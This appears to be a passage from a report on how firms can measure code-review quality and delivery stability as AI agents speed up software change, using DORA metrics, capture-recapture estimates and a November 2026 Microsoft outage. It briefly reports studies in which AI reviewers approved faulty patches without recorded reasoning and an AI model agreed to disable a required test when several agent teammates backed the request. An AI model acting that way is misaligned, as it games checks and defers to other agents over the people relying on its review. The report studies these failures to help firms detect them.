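*estimated total = Ana's faults × Ben's faults / shared faults = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30*

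Between them they found 25 different faults, so they missed about 5.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They tag the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the formula and mentions its use for software faults. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes how a team can use the estimate to decide whether to repeat an inspection.

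The formula assumes that Ben is as likely to find a fault that Ana missed as one that she found. If they tend to miss the same faults, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the changes contain another 10 faults that neither can recognize, because neither knows how the bank handles slow payments. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but there are 40 faults and they have missed 15.

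The estimate is also too low when some faults are so obvious that everyone finds them. If Ana and Ben had found 14 of the same faults instead of 10, the formula would give a total of about 21, which is also the number they would have found between them. Their review would look complete because they had both found the same easy faults.

False findings raise the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to the "ghost" animals that biologists create when they misread a genetic sample. If 5 of Ana's 20 findings are not faults and Ben reported none of those 5, the estimated total falls to 22.5 and the estimated number missed falls to 2.5. Someone should therefore confirm every finding before doing the calculation.

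The estimate also relies on only 10 shared faults, so chance could put the true total as high as about 36, even if every assumption holds. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested several versions of the method and found none accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, mostly because the versions substantially underestimated the number of faults. A firm with two reviewers should treat the estimate of 5 missed faults as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

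The test at least takes little time. If the invented firm gave 10 of its 750 weekly changes a second, independent review at its full standard of 48 minutes each, it would use 8 of its 250 review hours. It could pool the results over a few months to get longer lists of faults.

An organization would save even more time by using two AI reviewers, but they are especially likely to share blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small programs that broke the conventions of a particular field, such as how insurers calculate the premium for part of a year. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the fault and the family of models. One program used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. Five separate AI reviews all objected to a different part of the code and passed the method as correct, so their agreement would have suggested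 that they had missed nothing.

### What AI reviewers add

According to GitHub, more than one in five code reviews on its site now involve an agent. These agents could do some of the checking that people no longer have time for. Anthropic uses a team of AI agents to look for bugs in nearly every pull request, while people still decide what to approve. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system, and that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

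That is a real benefit, even though the figures come from a company that sells the system. But neither percentage measures how many faults the reviews miss. The first counts comments, which can increase while the same number of faults get through. The second covers only what the agents reported, so a reviewer that found 30 out of 100 faults and raised no false alarms would score perfectly. Engineers may also ignore a wrong comment without marking it as incorrect. Anthropic's retrospective on past incidents comes closer to measuring what gets through.

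A reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss many faults. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models review 90 agent-written patches (small code changes) that had passed the usual tests. Stricter tests and a further check showed that 55 were wrong. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones. At the low setting, it accepted 37 of the wrong ones. It approved 18 patches there without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of those were wrong, so AI reviewers can apparently approve without inspection too.

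The patches were deliberately hard cases, and for 32 of the wrong ones, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter tests checked. The study also had no human reviewers for comparison, and Shen and Zhang work for a company that makes an AI review tool. Even so, the better settings were clearly useful. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, as in the larger collection these came from, about one in eleven would still be wrong after review by Opus at high effort. That would be a good result for an extra check, but too many errors would remain if it were the only one.

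Adding more AI reviewers may not help much if none of them takes responsibility for the whole system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same software tasks. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent.

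The teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These differences statistically explained 84% of the gap between teams and single agents across the models. Pairing each coding agent with a reviewer did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was a written statement of the safety requirements, plus one agent responsible for making the whole system safe and authorized to change any part of it.

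These results don't show that Anthropic's review system misses more than a single agent would. Its agents all look for bugs, whereas those in the experiment divided up the work of building a program. Srinivasan and colleagues also set goals that no program could fully meet, so the teams' programs missed patients partly because they favored lower costs. All the models were Anthropic's. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points.

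AI approvals may also depend on how many teammates support a request. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to disable a required test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when at least four others supported the request. A firm whose agents review each other's work should therefore test the agents together under realistic conditions. The test should include planted faults that appear only when the parts of the work run together, since a reviewer of any one part is least likely to see those faults.

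## Reading failure rates, rollbacks and incidents

Planted faults test reviewers in advance, while the real faults that reviewers miss show up later as failed releases, rollbacks and incidents. Most software firms already record these, so the figures take little effort to collect. But when AI agents raise the rate of change, the figures can move in the wrong direction for weeks.

### The five delivery measures

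Many firms summarize their records with measures from DORA, a software delivery research program now part of Google. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines five of these measures and sorts them into two groups. DORA calls a release a "deployment."

| Measure | Definition | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | Number of releases in a period, or the time between them | Throughput |
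| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to having it in live use | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a release that fails and needs immediate intervention | Throughput |
| Change failure rate | Share of releases that need immediate intervention afterwards | Instability |
| Rework rate | Share of releases that were unplanned and resulted from an incident in live use | Instability |

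The change failure rate and the rework rate can differ a good deal. If a service has 100 releases in a month and four fail, its change failure rate is 4%. Engineers might resolve two of those failures by switching off the new feature, which takes no release, and the other two with three repair releases each. If those six repairs are among the 100 releases, the rework rate is 6%.

DORA added the rework rate in 2024. According to Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, DORA's researchers had come to see the change failure rate as a proxy for the amount of rework a team has to do, and they wanted to test that idea by measuring rework directly. In DORA's first study, in 2014, the change failure rate had not correlated significantly with the other measures.

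DORA also narrowed its definition of recovery time in 2023 to cover only failures that result from a change. The old metric, "mean time to recover", included failures with outside causes, such as a data center outage, so a firm whose dashboard still uses it can't compare its figure with DORA's.

Harvey describes the five measures as lagging indicators of how a team develops software and leading indicators of how well the organization performs and how its staff fare. Neither claim is about control, and a firm could perform well for a year while fewer and fewer of its engineers understood the code.

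### Counts and rates

At the invented firm, the change failure rate rose by only one percentage point after agents arrived. The number of failures rose much more.

| Each week | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes released | 250 | 750 |
| Change failure rate | 5% | 6% |
| Failures | 12.5 | 45 |
| Repair work, at 4 staff hours per failure | 50 hours | 180 hours |

The firm now has 3.6 times as many failures. Most of the increase comes from the greater number of changes, since there would have been 37.5 failures a week even at the old failure rate. Repairs take an extra 130 hours, which is more than half of the 250 hours the firm has for review, and the same engineers do both jobs.

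The failure rate can fall even as the number of failures rises. Suppose 2% of the firm's 400 routine changes fail, 6.8% of its 250 ordinary changes, and 20% of its 100 high-risk changes. That makes 8, 17 and 20 failures, or 45 in all. If agents then produce another 400 routine changes a week, failures rise to 53 but the overall rate drops from 6% to 4.6%, although no kind of change has become more reliable. Measuring each kind of change separately would avoid this illusion. Harvey similarly warns against blending the measures across teams, because their circumstances differ.

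The failure rate also depends on how many changes go out together. If the firm released its changes three at a time, and each had an independent 6% chance of failing, about 17% of releases would fail. A team can therefore lower its rate by splitting up its releases, without writing better code. Smaller releases are still worthwhile because engineers can recover more easily when one fails, but a manager who sets a target for the rate should expect some of the improvement to come from release size alone.

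### Failures that surface late

The figures above are calculated as if each failure shows up in the same week as the release that caused it. Suppose instead that every failure at the invented firm takes four weeks to show up, and that the number of changes triples overnight.

| Period | Changes released each week | Failures that surface each week | Rate recorded at the time | Eventual rate for those changes |
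|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 250 | 12.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Weeks 1–4 with agents | 750 | 12.5 | 1.7% | 6% |
| Week 5 onward | 750 | 45 | 6% | 6% |

In the first month, the firm's failure rate appears to fall by two-thirds because the firm is dividing failures from the old, slower period by the new, larger number of changes. A four-week trial of AI agents would therefore report a misleadingly low failure rate.

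When a firm slows down, the recorded failure rate is too high instead of too low. If alarmed managers cut back to 250 changes a week in week 10, the earlier changes would keep causing 45 failures a week for another month. The recorded rate would jump to 18%, and the managers might well conclude that slowing down had made things worse.

The firm can fix this by assigning each failure to the week its change shipped. Engineers then have to trace each failure to a particular change, but they often need to do that anyway to repair it. Recent weeks will look too good because some of their failures haven't surfaced yet, so the firm should mark those weeks as incomplete. To compare weeks fairly, it can count only the failures found within a fixed period after release, such as 14 days.

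A firm with enough failure history can also estimate how many failures are still to come. If 40% of failures usually surface within a week of release, and changes released a week ago have caused 18 so far, the total should be about 45, so about 27 more are still to come. Insurers estimate late claims in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if agents' faults take longer to surface than people's did, which is plausible if automated tests now catch the obvious ones before release.

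### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Some faults stay hidden for much longer than four weeks. On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), and disrupted many other Microsoft services.

Microsoft traced the outage to a July update meant to fix an earlier problem, according to its preliminary report, which is quoted at length in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The update went to the gateway servers that carry traffic to Microsoft's services, and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a flaw that, under certain loads, made processes compete for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding.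 Microsoft's load tests missed the flaw because they used older, weaker machines, which were less prone to it.

By the afternoon of 12 November, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved onto the gateway that email depended on, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and the US working day was reaching its peak. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overwhelmed those too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue, but its final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributed it to planned maintenance. The final report added that the three conditions together were within normal limits and would have done no harm without the flaw.

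The July update would have counted as a success in that month's change failure rate. It is unclear whether it would ever have counted as a failure, because DORA's definition refers to immediate intervention after a release, and a team could reasonably decide that November was too late to qualify. If a team did record the failure, but in the week of the outage, it would wrongly attribute the July mistake to changes made in November.

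buckleyPLANET's *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) advises firms investigating a major incident to look back 90 days or more, instead of one or two weeks. Even 90 days would not have been quite enough here, since they reach back only to 14 August. Microsoft paused all its releases less than three hours into the outage, which was a sensible precaution but could not remove a fault that was already in place.

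On 13 November, Microsoft described the outage as "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. At that point the company was blaming an earlier network capacity upgrade, and its preliminary report on the July update came two days later. The statement is good evidence that no agent set off the outage, but weaker evidence about how Microsoft wrote the July code. Either way, the case illustrates delay, and we can learn little from it about AI-accelerated change.

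### What a change in rollbacks can mean

The July fault was also harder to remove because it was several months old. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change could not quickly undo one that old, executive vice president Charles Lamanna said in a statement quoted in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behavior.

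Two other failures that year ended much sooner. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* (2026) gives the times for a January failure that affected Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft's customer notice *MO1387691* (2026) gives the times for a failure in June.

| Failure in 2026 | How Microsoft ended it | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 15 January | Reversed a configuration change | 42 minutes from acknowledgment |
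| Microsoft 365, 11 June | Rolled back a recent release | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Wrote and installed a new update | 23 hours 50 minutes |

Three incidents are too few to show how much of the difference is due to the age of the change. The November failure was also very large, and servers that engineers restored failed again under the waiting traffic.

Rollbacks are a tempting warning signal because they are easy to count. But when each rollback reverses one failed release, the count depends on three quantities:

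*rollbacks = releases × change failure rate × share of failures ended by rollback*

If engineers at the invented firm used to roll back 80% of failures, they made 250 × 5% × 80% = 10 rollbacks a week. There are now 45 failures a week. If engineers roll back only 22% of them, they still make about 10 rollbacks a week, so a chart of rollbacks would stay flat while failures more than tripled.

A rise or a fall is just as ambiguous, so the firm needs other measures alongside the count.

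| Rollbacks | Possible reason | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Changes are worse | More failures, more harm to customers |
| Rise | Engineers reverse bad changes sooner | Shorter recovery, less harm per failure |
| Fall | Changes are better | Fewer failures, less rework |
| Fall | Engineers repair faults with further edits | Failures steady, rework rate up |
| Fall | Engineers can no longer undo changes | Failures steady, recovery longer, more failed attempts at rollback |

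The change failure rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of rise in rollbacks. A team that starts reversing anything suspicious will record more failures as well as more rollbacks, because each reversal counts as an immediate intervention. Harm to customers is better evidence. If the invented shop reverses a release after five minutes, with three customer payments charged twice, it has had a failure but handled it well.

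It is harder to tell why engineers have started repairing faults instead of rolling back. A repair is sensible when the fault is obvious and the fix is one line. It is a bad sign when they can't roll back, perhaps because customers' data is already in the new format or because later changes depend on the faulty one. Release records may not show which it was. Microsoft's November repair, for example, restored the old behavior but went out as a new update. After each failure, engineers should therefore record whether they could have rolled back, why not if they couldn't, and how old the faulty change was. A rising age would suggest that faults are staying hidden until they are harder to undo.

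At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise. But the number of pull requests roughly tripled, so a steady share would still mean about three times as many reversals.

### Severity and near misses

A failure count gives a five-minute fault the same weight as a day-long outage. Multiplying the customers affected by the minutes lost corrects this, but a few large failures then dominate the total. Suppose 44 of the invented firm's 45 failures each affect 100 customers for five minutes, and the other affects 10,000 customers for a day. That one failure accounts for more than 99% of the total. The total is a fair measure of damage, but it varies too much from week to week to give much warning.

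A firm can instead define a few severity levels by a failure's effects, such as any customer being charged twice or the checkout being down for more than ten minutes, and chart each level separately. The definitions have to stay fixed, because when failures triple, engineers who are tired of being woken at night have an incentive to classify serious failures as minor.

Minor failures are common enough to measure as a rate, but they warn of a disaster only if they share its causes. The same is true of near misses, events that would have become incidents if something hadn't stopped them. Microsoft had near misses on the day of its outage. Teams traffic moved at 01:07 UTC, and in the hours that followed, isolated servers began to fail while automatic recovery compensated. Microsoft's monitoring did not flag connection problems until 16:03. buckleyPLANET asks whether a firm's monitoring would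 alert anyone when automation keeps fixing the same small failures.

An alert on those repairs could have given Microsoft up to 15 hours' extra warning, but probably much less, because the load climbed gradually and some servers fail even on a normal day. A warning hours ahead may still leave enough time to move traffic elsewhere, but far too little to improve code review.

A firm can get earlier warning by recording what caught each fault. Suppose that out of every 100 known faults, tests and reviewers used to stop 80, a trial release to a few customers exposed 15, and 5 reached everyone. If those numbers become 60, 35 and 5, the share that reaches everyone hasn't changed, but the firm now relies much more on the trial release, its last safeguard. Better monitoring of trial releases could produce a similar shift, so the firm should check its records to see whether past shifts of this kind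 came before worse failures.

### Failures missing from the records

All these measures depend on someone recording the failure. An engineer who fixes a fault in ten minutes may see no point in filing an incident report, and an agent that repairs a live service may leave only a log entry that nobody reads. People also report less when managers blame them for failures or reward teams for having few. A drop in recorded incidents during an unusually busy quarter may therefore reflect underreporting.

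A firm can check its incident log against records kept for other reasons, such as refunds, complaints and urgent releases. The two-list estimate for missed code faults also works here. If the log for one week contains 30 failures, customer complaints reveal 18, and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 30 × 18 / 12 = 45. The two lists contain 36 different failures, so about 9 are missing from both. As with code faults, the true number is probably higher.

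When a firm starts looking harder for failures, it will find more of them. It should use the new method to count the failures in some earlier weeks again before deciding that things have become worse.

### Attributing an incident to AI

If incidents rise after a firm adopts agents, its managers will want to know how many the agents caused. A simple count can mislead them. Suppose agents make 600 of the invented firm's 750 weekly changes, and 36 of the 45 failures trace back to those changes. Agents then account for 80% of the failures, but they also make 80% of the changes, so their changes fail as often as people's do, 6% of the time. Even a difference between the two rates would be hard to interpret, because firms give agents different work from people.

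"Caused by AI" can also mean that an agent wrote the faulty code, approved it, released it, or made a mistake while running the live system. In its brief statement about its outage, Microsoft did not specify which of these it was ruling out.

AI can contribute to a failure even in a change made without it. A reviewer with too many agent-written changes to check might spend 20 minutes instead of 48 on one that a colleague wrote by hand, and miss the fault. The firm would record the failure as human error by the author and the reviewer, and would have no reason to connect it with the agents.

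A yes-or-no label for AI involvement is therefore less useful than a few facts about each failure: who or what wrote the change, who reviewed it and for how long, and how heavy the review load was that week. The firm could then see whether failures are concentrated among hastily reviewed changes, whoever wrote them. It would also need the same facts for a sample of changes that did not fail, because hasty review may be just as common among those.

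## What DevOps studies found when AI raised the rate of change

A firm can use its own records to see how its failures relate to hasty review, but we need data from many firms to learn what usually happens when AI speeds up change. Most of that data comes from DORA, which surveys people who work in software, and from Faros, DX and CircleCI, whose products collect records from their customers' development tools.

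DORA, Faros, DX and CircleCI all have a commercial interest in their results. DORA belongs to Google Cloud, which sells AI coding tools. Faros and DX sell ways to measure software teams, and CircleCI sells automated building and testing. Their data mostly point to more activity and less stability as AI use grows, but the size of these changes varies enormously between them.

### Speed and stability before AI

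DORA's best-known result from before AI was that teams could release software often and still have few failures. Gene Kim, who worked on the early studies, recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that reliability seemed to require smaller and far more frequent releases. DORA's 2014 result on the change failure rate, mentioned earlier, shows that this pattern was not universal.

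The 2025 report calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. It sorts respondents into seven groups by delivery performance, burnout and other factors. Two groups, which make up about 40% of the sample, combine above-average speed with low instability. Another 15% are in a stable but slow group, and 7% are in a slow and unstable one.

DORA compared different teams at one time and did not follow the same team as it got faster, so its findings don't show that a team can speed up without becoming less stable.

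| Team | Releases a week before AI | Failure rate before | Releases a week with AI | Failure rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good automated tests | 20 | 4% | 60 | 6% |
| Poor automated tests | 2 | 15% | 4 | 20% |

Both teams become less stable as they speed up. But the faster team is the more stable one both before and after, so a survey at either time would show a positive correlation between speed and stability.

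### DORA's surveys on AI

In its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. A summary of the survey also linked the increase in adoption to a 3.4% improvement in code quality (DORA, 2024). Respondents could have been right about both, because better code can still cause more failed releases if there is much more of it to check.

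For its 2025 report, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people between 13 June and 21 July 2025, and 90% of them used AI at work. People with higher AI adoption now reported higher throughput but still reported more instability. Of the ten outcomes in the analysis, only individual effectiveness had a stronger link to AI adoption than instability did. Even the strongest links were modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

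These estimates compare people who have similar traits, environments and processes but different scores for AI adoption. The score combines how much people relied on AI over three months, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem. It doesn't count changes, so the survey cannot show how much a team can speed up before it becomes less stable. The survey also cannot show whether AI adoption or instability came first, since people on unstable teams may turn to AI for help with repairs.

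The survey is also too coarse to detect a small deterioration. Respondents estimated their change failure rate by choosing a range, such as 4–8% or 8–16%. If the rate rose from 5% to 6%, as it did at the invented firm, a respondent would choose the same range both times.

Still, the result on instability is more convincing than the favorable ones, because bias should have made instability look smaller. People who trust AI have some reason to judge its effects favorably, and Google has a reason to want good news.

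DORA found no evidence that instability had a less harmful effect on outcomes such as product performance and burnout when AI adoption was higher. It was testing some people's argument that instability matters less with AI because teams can repair faults faster.

DORA's results are harder to compare between years because it changed its definitions. When it added the rework rate in 2024, it also moved recovery time into its throughput measure (RedMonk, 2024). It then designed a new measure of AI adoption for 2025. Part of the switch from lower to higher throughput may come from that new measure, but higher instability appeared in both years.

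In the 2025 survey, 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode. The results therefore mostly describe people using chat and code completion, which produce changes more slowly than several agents working at once.

### The rise from 5% to 6%

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) includes a sample calculation of what AI might cost and earn. Its failure rates of 5% and 6% are assumptions about an invented firm, though a reader could easily mistake them for survey results.

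The sample company makes 50 releases a year before AI and 56 with it. Each failure lasts four hours, and each hour costs $100,000:

*before AI: 50 × 5% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000*

*with AI: 56 × 6% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000*

The extra cost is $344,000 a year. Of this, $120,000 comes from more releases and would arise even if the failure rate stayed at 5%. InfoQ's (2026) summary correctly describes the 6% as an assumption. DORA wrote the report with a Google Cloud consulting team and invites readers to enter their own figures, so the 6% is not evidence of what AI does.

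### What Faros found in its customers' records

Faros uses telemetry (data that tools record automatically) from code repositories, task trackers and incident systems. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page summarizes its first report on AI, *The AI Productivity Paradox Report 2025*, which covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams.

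| Measure | Change in the 2025 report | Change in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review | +91% | +441% (median), +200% (average) |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | Not reported | +242.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% |
| Size of pull requests | +154% | +51.3% |

Faros compared the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when that team used it most, so the figures are percentage changes, not levels. A 242.7% increase could mean going from 1 incident per 1,000 pull requests to about 3, or from 10 to 34, which would call for very different responses.

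Faros warns that the two reports are independent samples with different sizes, periods and mixes of companies, so they do not form a time series. Yet the same report calls the difference in the bug figures "a concerning acceleration." If the table showed a trend, it would also show AI's effect on pull request size shrinking by two-thirds.

The 91% increase in review time came from Faros' records, not from DORA's survey. Many web pages credit the 2025 figures to DORA. *AI Impact Brief*, for example, presents them as results of DORA's 2025 report. The confusion may come from articles such as Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which puts Faros' own figures under a headline about DORA.

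Faros' method also makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI. AI use grew over the two years, so a team's low-use quarters will mostly be its earlier ones. The comparison therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed over that time, such as new staff, a reorganization or more thorough incident reporting.

Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use. This tends to exaggerate the average size of the published effects, because measures that moved a lot by chance are more likely to pass the significance test. It also leaves out measures that stayed steady, which is a serious gap because a useful early warning must do more than rise whenever a firm adopts AI.

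The bug figures are roughly consistent. If bugs per developer rose 54% and merged pull requests per developer rose 16.2%, bugs per pull request should have risen by about 33%, and Faros reports 28.7%.

The incident figures are much harder to reconcile. Faros reports that monthly incidents rose 57.9%. If the number of developers stayed the same, that implies about 36% more incidents per pull request, far below 242.7%. The two figures may come from different companies, since Faros requires data from only six companies for each measure. Averaging percentages could also produce such a gap. If one team goes from 1 incident to 5 and another stays at 20, the average increase is 200%, but the total rises only 19%, from 21 to 25.

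Incidents probably increased in these companies, but 242.7% is not a reliable estimate of how much. The 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without review may also be misleading. If Faros counted these pull requests rather than their share of all merges, much of the increase would reflect a larger number of merges overall.

Faros found no significant link between AI adoption and company-wide performance in its 2025 data, including on DORA's measures. Faros suggests that uneven adoption and delays later in the process offset the teams' gains. If so, company-wide averages could also hide worsening performance within a team.

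### What DX and CircleCI add

DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 organizations that use DX's platform. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the median number of pull requests per engineer, adjusted for complexity, rose 37%, and most groups of organizations released software more often.

DX also surveys developers about "change confidence," meaning how much they trust that their changes won't break anything. In Reock's report, this confidence fell by 6.1%, while developers' ratings of how easy their code was to understand and modify rose by 3.8%. One possible reason is that AI can explain the code a developer is looking at without showing what else depends on it. If so, falling confidence could be an early sign that people are losing the ability to predict what a change will do. It could also mean that developers have become more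 realistic.

Reock also reports that change failure rates have become more volatile, with some organizations' rates now varying by up to three percentage points above or below a 4% benchmark. Firms with few releases would see swings that large by chance. If a firm makes 50 releases a quarter and each has a 4% chance of failing, its recorded rate will be more than three points away from 4% in about 27% of quarters. With 500 releases a quarter, this would almost never happen.

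More frequent releases should make the recorded rate steadier, so a real rise in volatility would be worth investigating. Reock attributes the rise to AI, while acknowledging that similar swings occurred before. But DX has no comparison group because more than 90% of developers now use AI, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes.

CircleCI's figures, described earlier, showed more activity on the branches where developers prepare changes and less on the main branch. These figures don't measure harm, and a firm that deliberately holds back unchecked changes could produce the same pattern.

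### Where the data disagree

It isn't clear whether AI leads firms to release software more often. DX found increases in most groups, while Faros found 11% fewer releases a week in the roughly 10% of its data that included this measure. A backlog can grow whether releases become more or less frequent, depending on how many changes go into each one.

Failure rates differ even more. DX uses 4% as its industry benchmark, but only about 17% of DORA's 2025 respondents reported a rate of 4% or less, and about 38% reported more than 16%. Differences in definitions and in the kinds of company surveyed may explain some of this. A rate of 8% is twice DX's benchmark but compares well with the rates DORA's respondents reported, so a firm's own past record is a better guide than either.

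Review times don't always rise either. *AI Writes Most of Your Code Now. That's the Problem* mentions a company whose review cycle became 31.8% shorter. Review could be faster because AI gives useful help or because people inspect less, and only a test of what reviewers catch would show which.

DORA and Faros also disagree about whether good engineering protects a firm. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey writes that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability if a firm's foundations are weak. Faros found the same deterioration in organizations with strong engineering before AI as in others. It argues that surveys capture how developers feel and miss harm that appears later, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because DORA's survey also found more instability.

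Faros' use of percentages may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose incidents double at two firms, from 2 to 4 at the stronger one and from 20 to 40 at the weaker one. The weaker firm has 20 extra incidents to deal with and the stronger one has only 2, but both increases are 100%, so good engineering appears to make no difference.

Self-selection affects all these sources. Faros, DX and CircleCI have data only on firms that chose their products, and teams that expect to benefit from AI may adopt it first. Randomly assigning who uses AI would normally solve the second problem, but this has become difficult. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a follow-up study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

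Developers' own impressions are not a reliable substitute for telemetry. In an earlier METR study cited by DORA, developers who used AI took 19% longer but believed it had made them 20% more efficient. Telemetry avoids that error, but it can't show whether reviewers thought about a change before approving it.

Google benefits from good news about AI, while Faros and DX can sell more measurement tools if customers are worried. Since sources with these opposing commercial interests all report some loss of stability, the direction of the effect is fairly credible, at least for the kinds of firm they cover, but its size remains very uncertain.

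### An adjustment cost or a lasting mismatch

If AI makes releases less stable, the problem might fade as firms get used to the tools. In its 2026 report, DORA argues that performance follows a "J-curve," dipping after a firm adopts AI and later rising above its original level. During the dip, developers are learning the tools and spending extra time checking AI's output, and testing and approval have not yet adapted to the larger volume of changes. DORA calls the cost of this period "tuition" and counts the higher instability as part of that cost.

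The change in throughput between DORA's two surveys gives this view some support. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see "throughput starting to inch up first before instability goes down." That order is plausible, since managers usually press for speed first. But instability had not gone down in the 2025 survey, so the later fall was still a prediction.

AI may instead keep the number of changes above what a firm can check. Practice might shorten each review or lead to better code, but a firm can use up that gain by making more changes. One developer told DORA that stakeholders now expected more work in less time. If the invented firm halved its review time per change and then doubled its changes again, its ratio of load to capacity would still be 2.4.

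Faros takes this second view, arguing that production quality worsens as AI adoption deepens. DORA also considered it in 2025, suggesting that established engineering practices may no longer be enough. However, none of this evidence covers firms for long after their AI use levels off, the period for which the two explanations would predict different results.

Both could also be partly right. DORA notes that AI capabilities can improve greatly within months. If a firm needs six months to adjust to a tool but adopts a much more capable one every four, it will always be adjusting, even though the problems each tool causes are temporary.

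A firm could distinguish between the explanations by tracking failures per change after its volume of changes stops growing. If the trouble is temporary, the failure rate should fall even though the volume remains high. If the firm is making more changes than it can review, the rate should stay high until it adds review capacity or makes fewer changes.

That test works only if someone sets a time limit beforehand. Without one, a manager can explain away any bad result as part of the dip. DORA writes that the dip's depth and duration are unpredictable, although its sample calculation assumes a 15% loss of productivity for three months. DORA is right that firms sometimes abandon useful changes too early, but a firm that expects instability may also dismiss a real warning.

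### Whether any indicator gave early warning

The data from DORA, Faros, DX and CircleCI don't show that any indicator moves before firms lose control and stays steady at firms that keep it. DORA asked people about AI use and instability in the same survey. Faros and DX have records over time, but their reports compare periods and don't identify which organizations later lost control. CircleCI's data on branch activity don't show whether people could still explain, stop or undo what they released.

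DORA nonetheless calls its delivery measures an "operational early warning system." They might give useful warning of some problems, but DORA's report doesn't test whether they predict loss of control. They also have the delays and blind spots described in the previous section.

Older research shows that measurements of change can at least predict defects. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) studied code churn in Windows Server 2003, meaning the amount of code that developers add, change or delete over a period. The amount alone predicted defects poorly, but it predicted them well when measured relative to factors such as component size and the time over which the changes took place.

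For example, changing 300 lines affects 30% of a 1,000-line component but only 0.3% of a 100,000-line one. Nagappan and Ball used a set of such relative measures to distinguish fault-prone program files from others with 89% accuracy. Similarly, McIntosh and colleagues found a link between undiscussed changes and later defects, as described earlier.

This is better evidence of prediction than the recent AI reports provide, but it is about defects in parts of a product, not an organization's loss of control. A firm may have many defects and still be able to find and reverse every one.

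The relationship between churn and defects may also have changed. When people wrote all the code, heavy churn could indicate that they were struggling with a difficult component. An agent can rewrite the same component in minutes because someone asked for a tidier version. Firms would need to test whether churn still predicts defects in agent-written code before relying on it.

The 2005 result also doesn't directly apply to Faros' finding that churn rose 861%, because Faros measures churn differently, as lines deleted divided by lines added. Faros acknowledges that the increase could come from useful work, such as replacing old systems, as well as from developers throwing away bad code.

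### The study that is needed

A suitable study would follow several hundred organizations for perhaps two years. At the start, researchers would choose the indicators and define exactly what counts as losing control. One possible definition is a serious incident in which engineers could not identify the responsible change, or could not stop or reverse it, within a set number of hours. The people judging whether this had happened should not see the indicators, because worrying readings might influence them.

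Each month, the organizations would record the number of changes, the ratio of review load to capacity, the share of planted faults that reviewers caught, their failure rates, and their developers' confidence in changes. They would have to keep the definitions of these measures fixed. Researchers could then check whether an indicator crossed a chosen level before an organization lost control, and how often it crossed that level when no loss of control followed.

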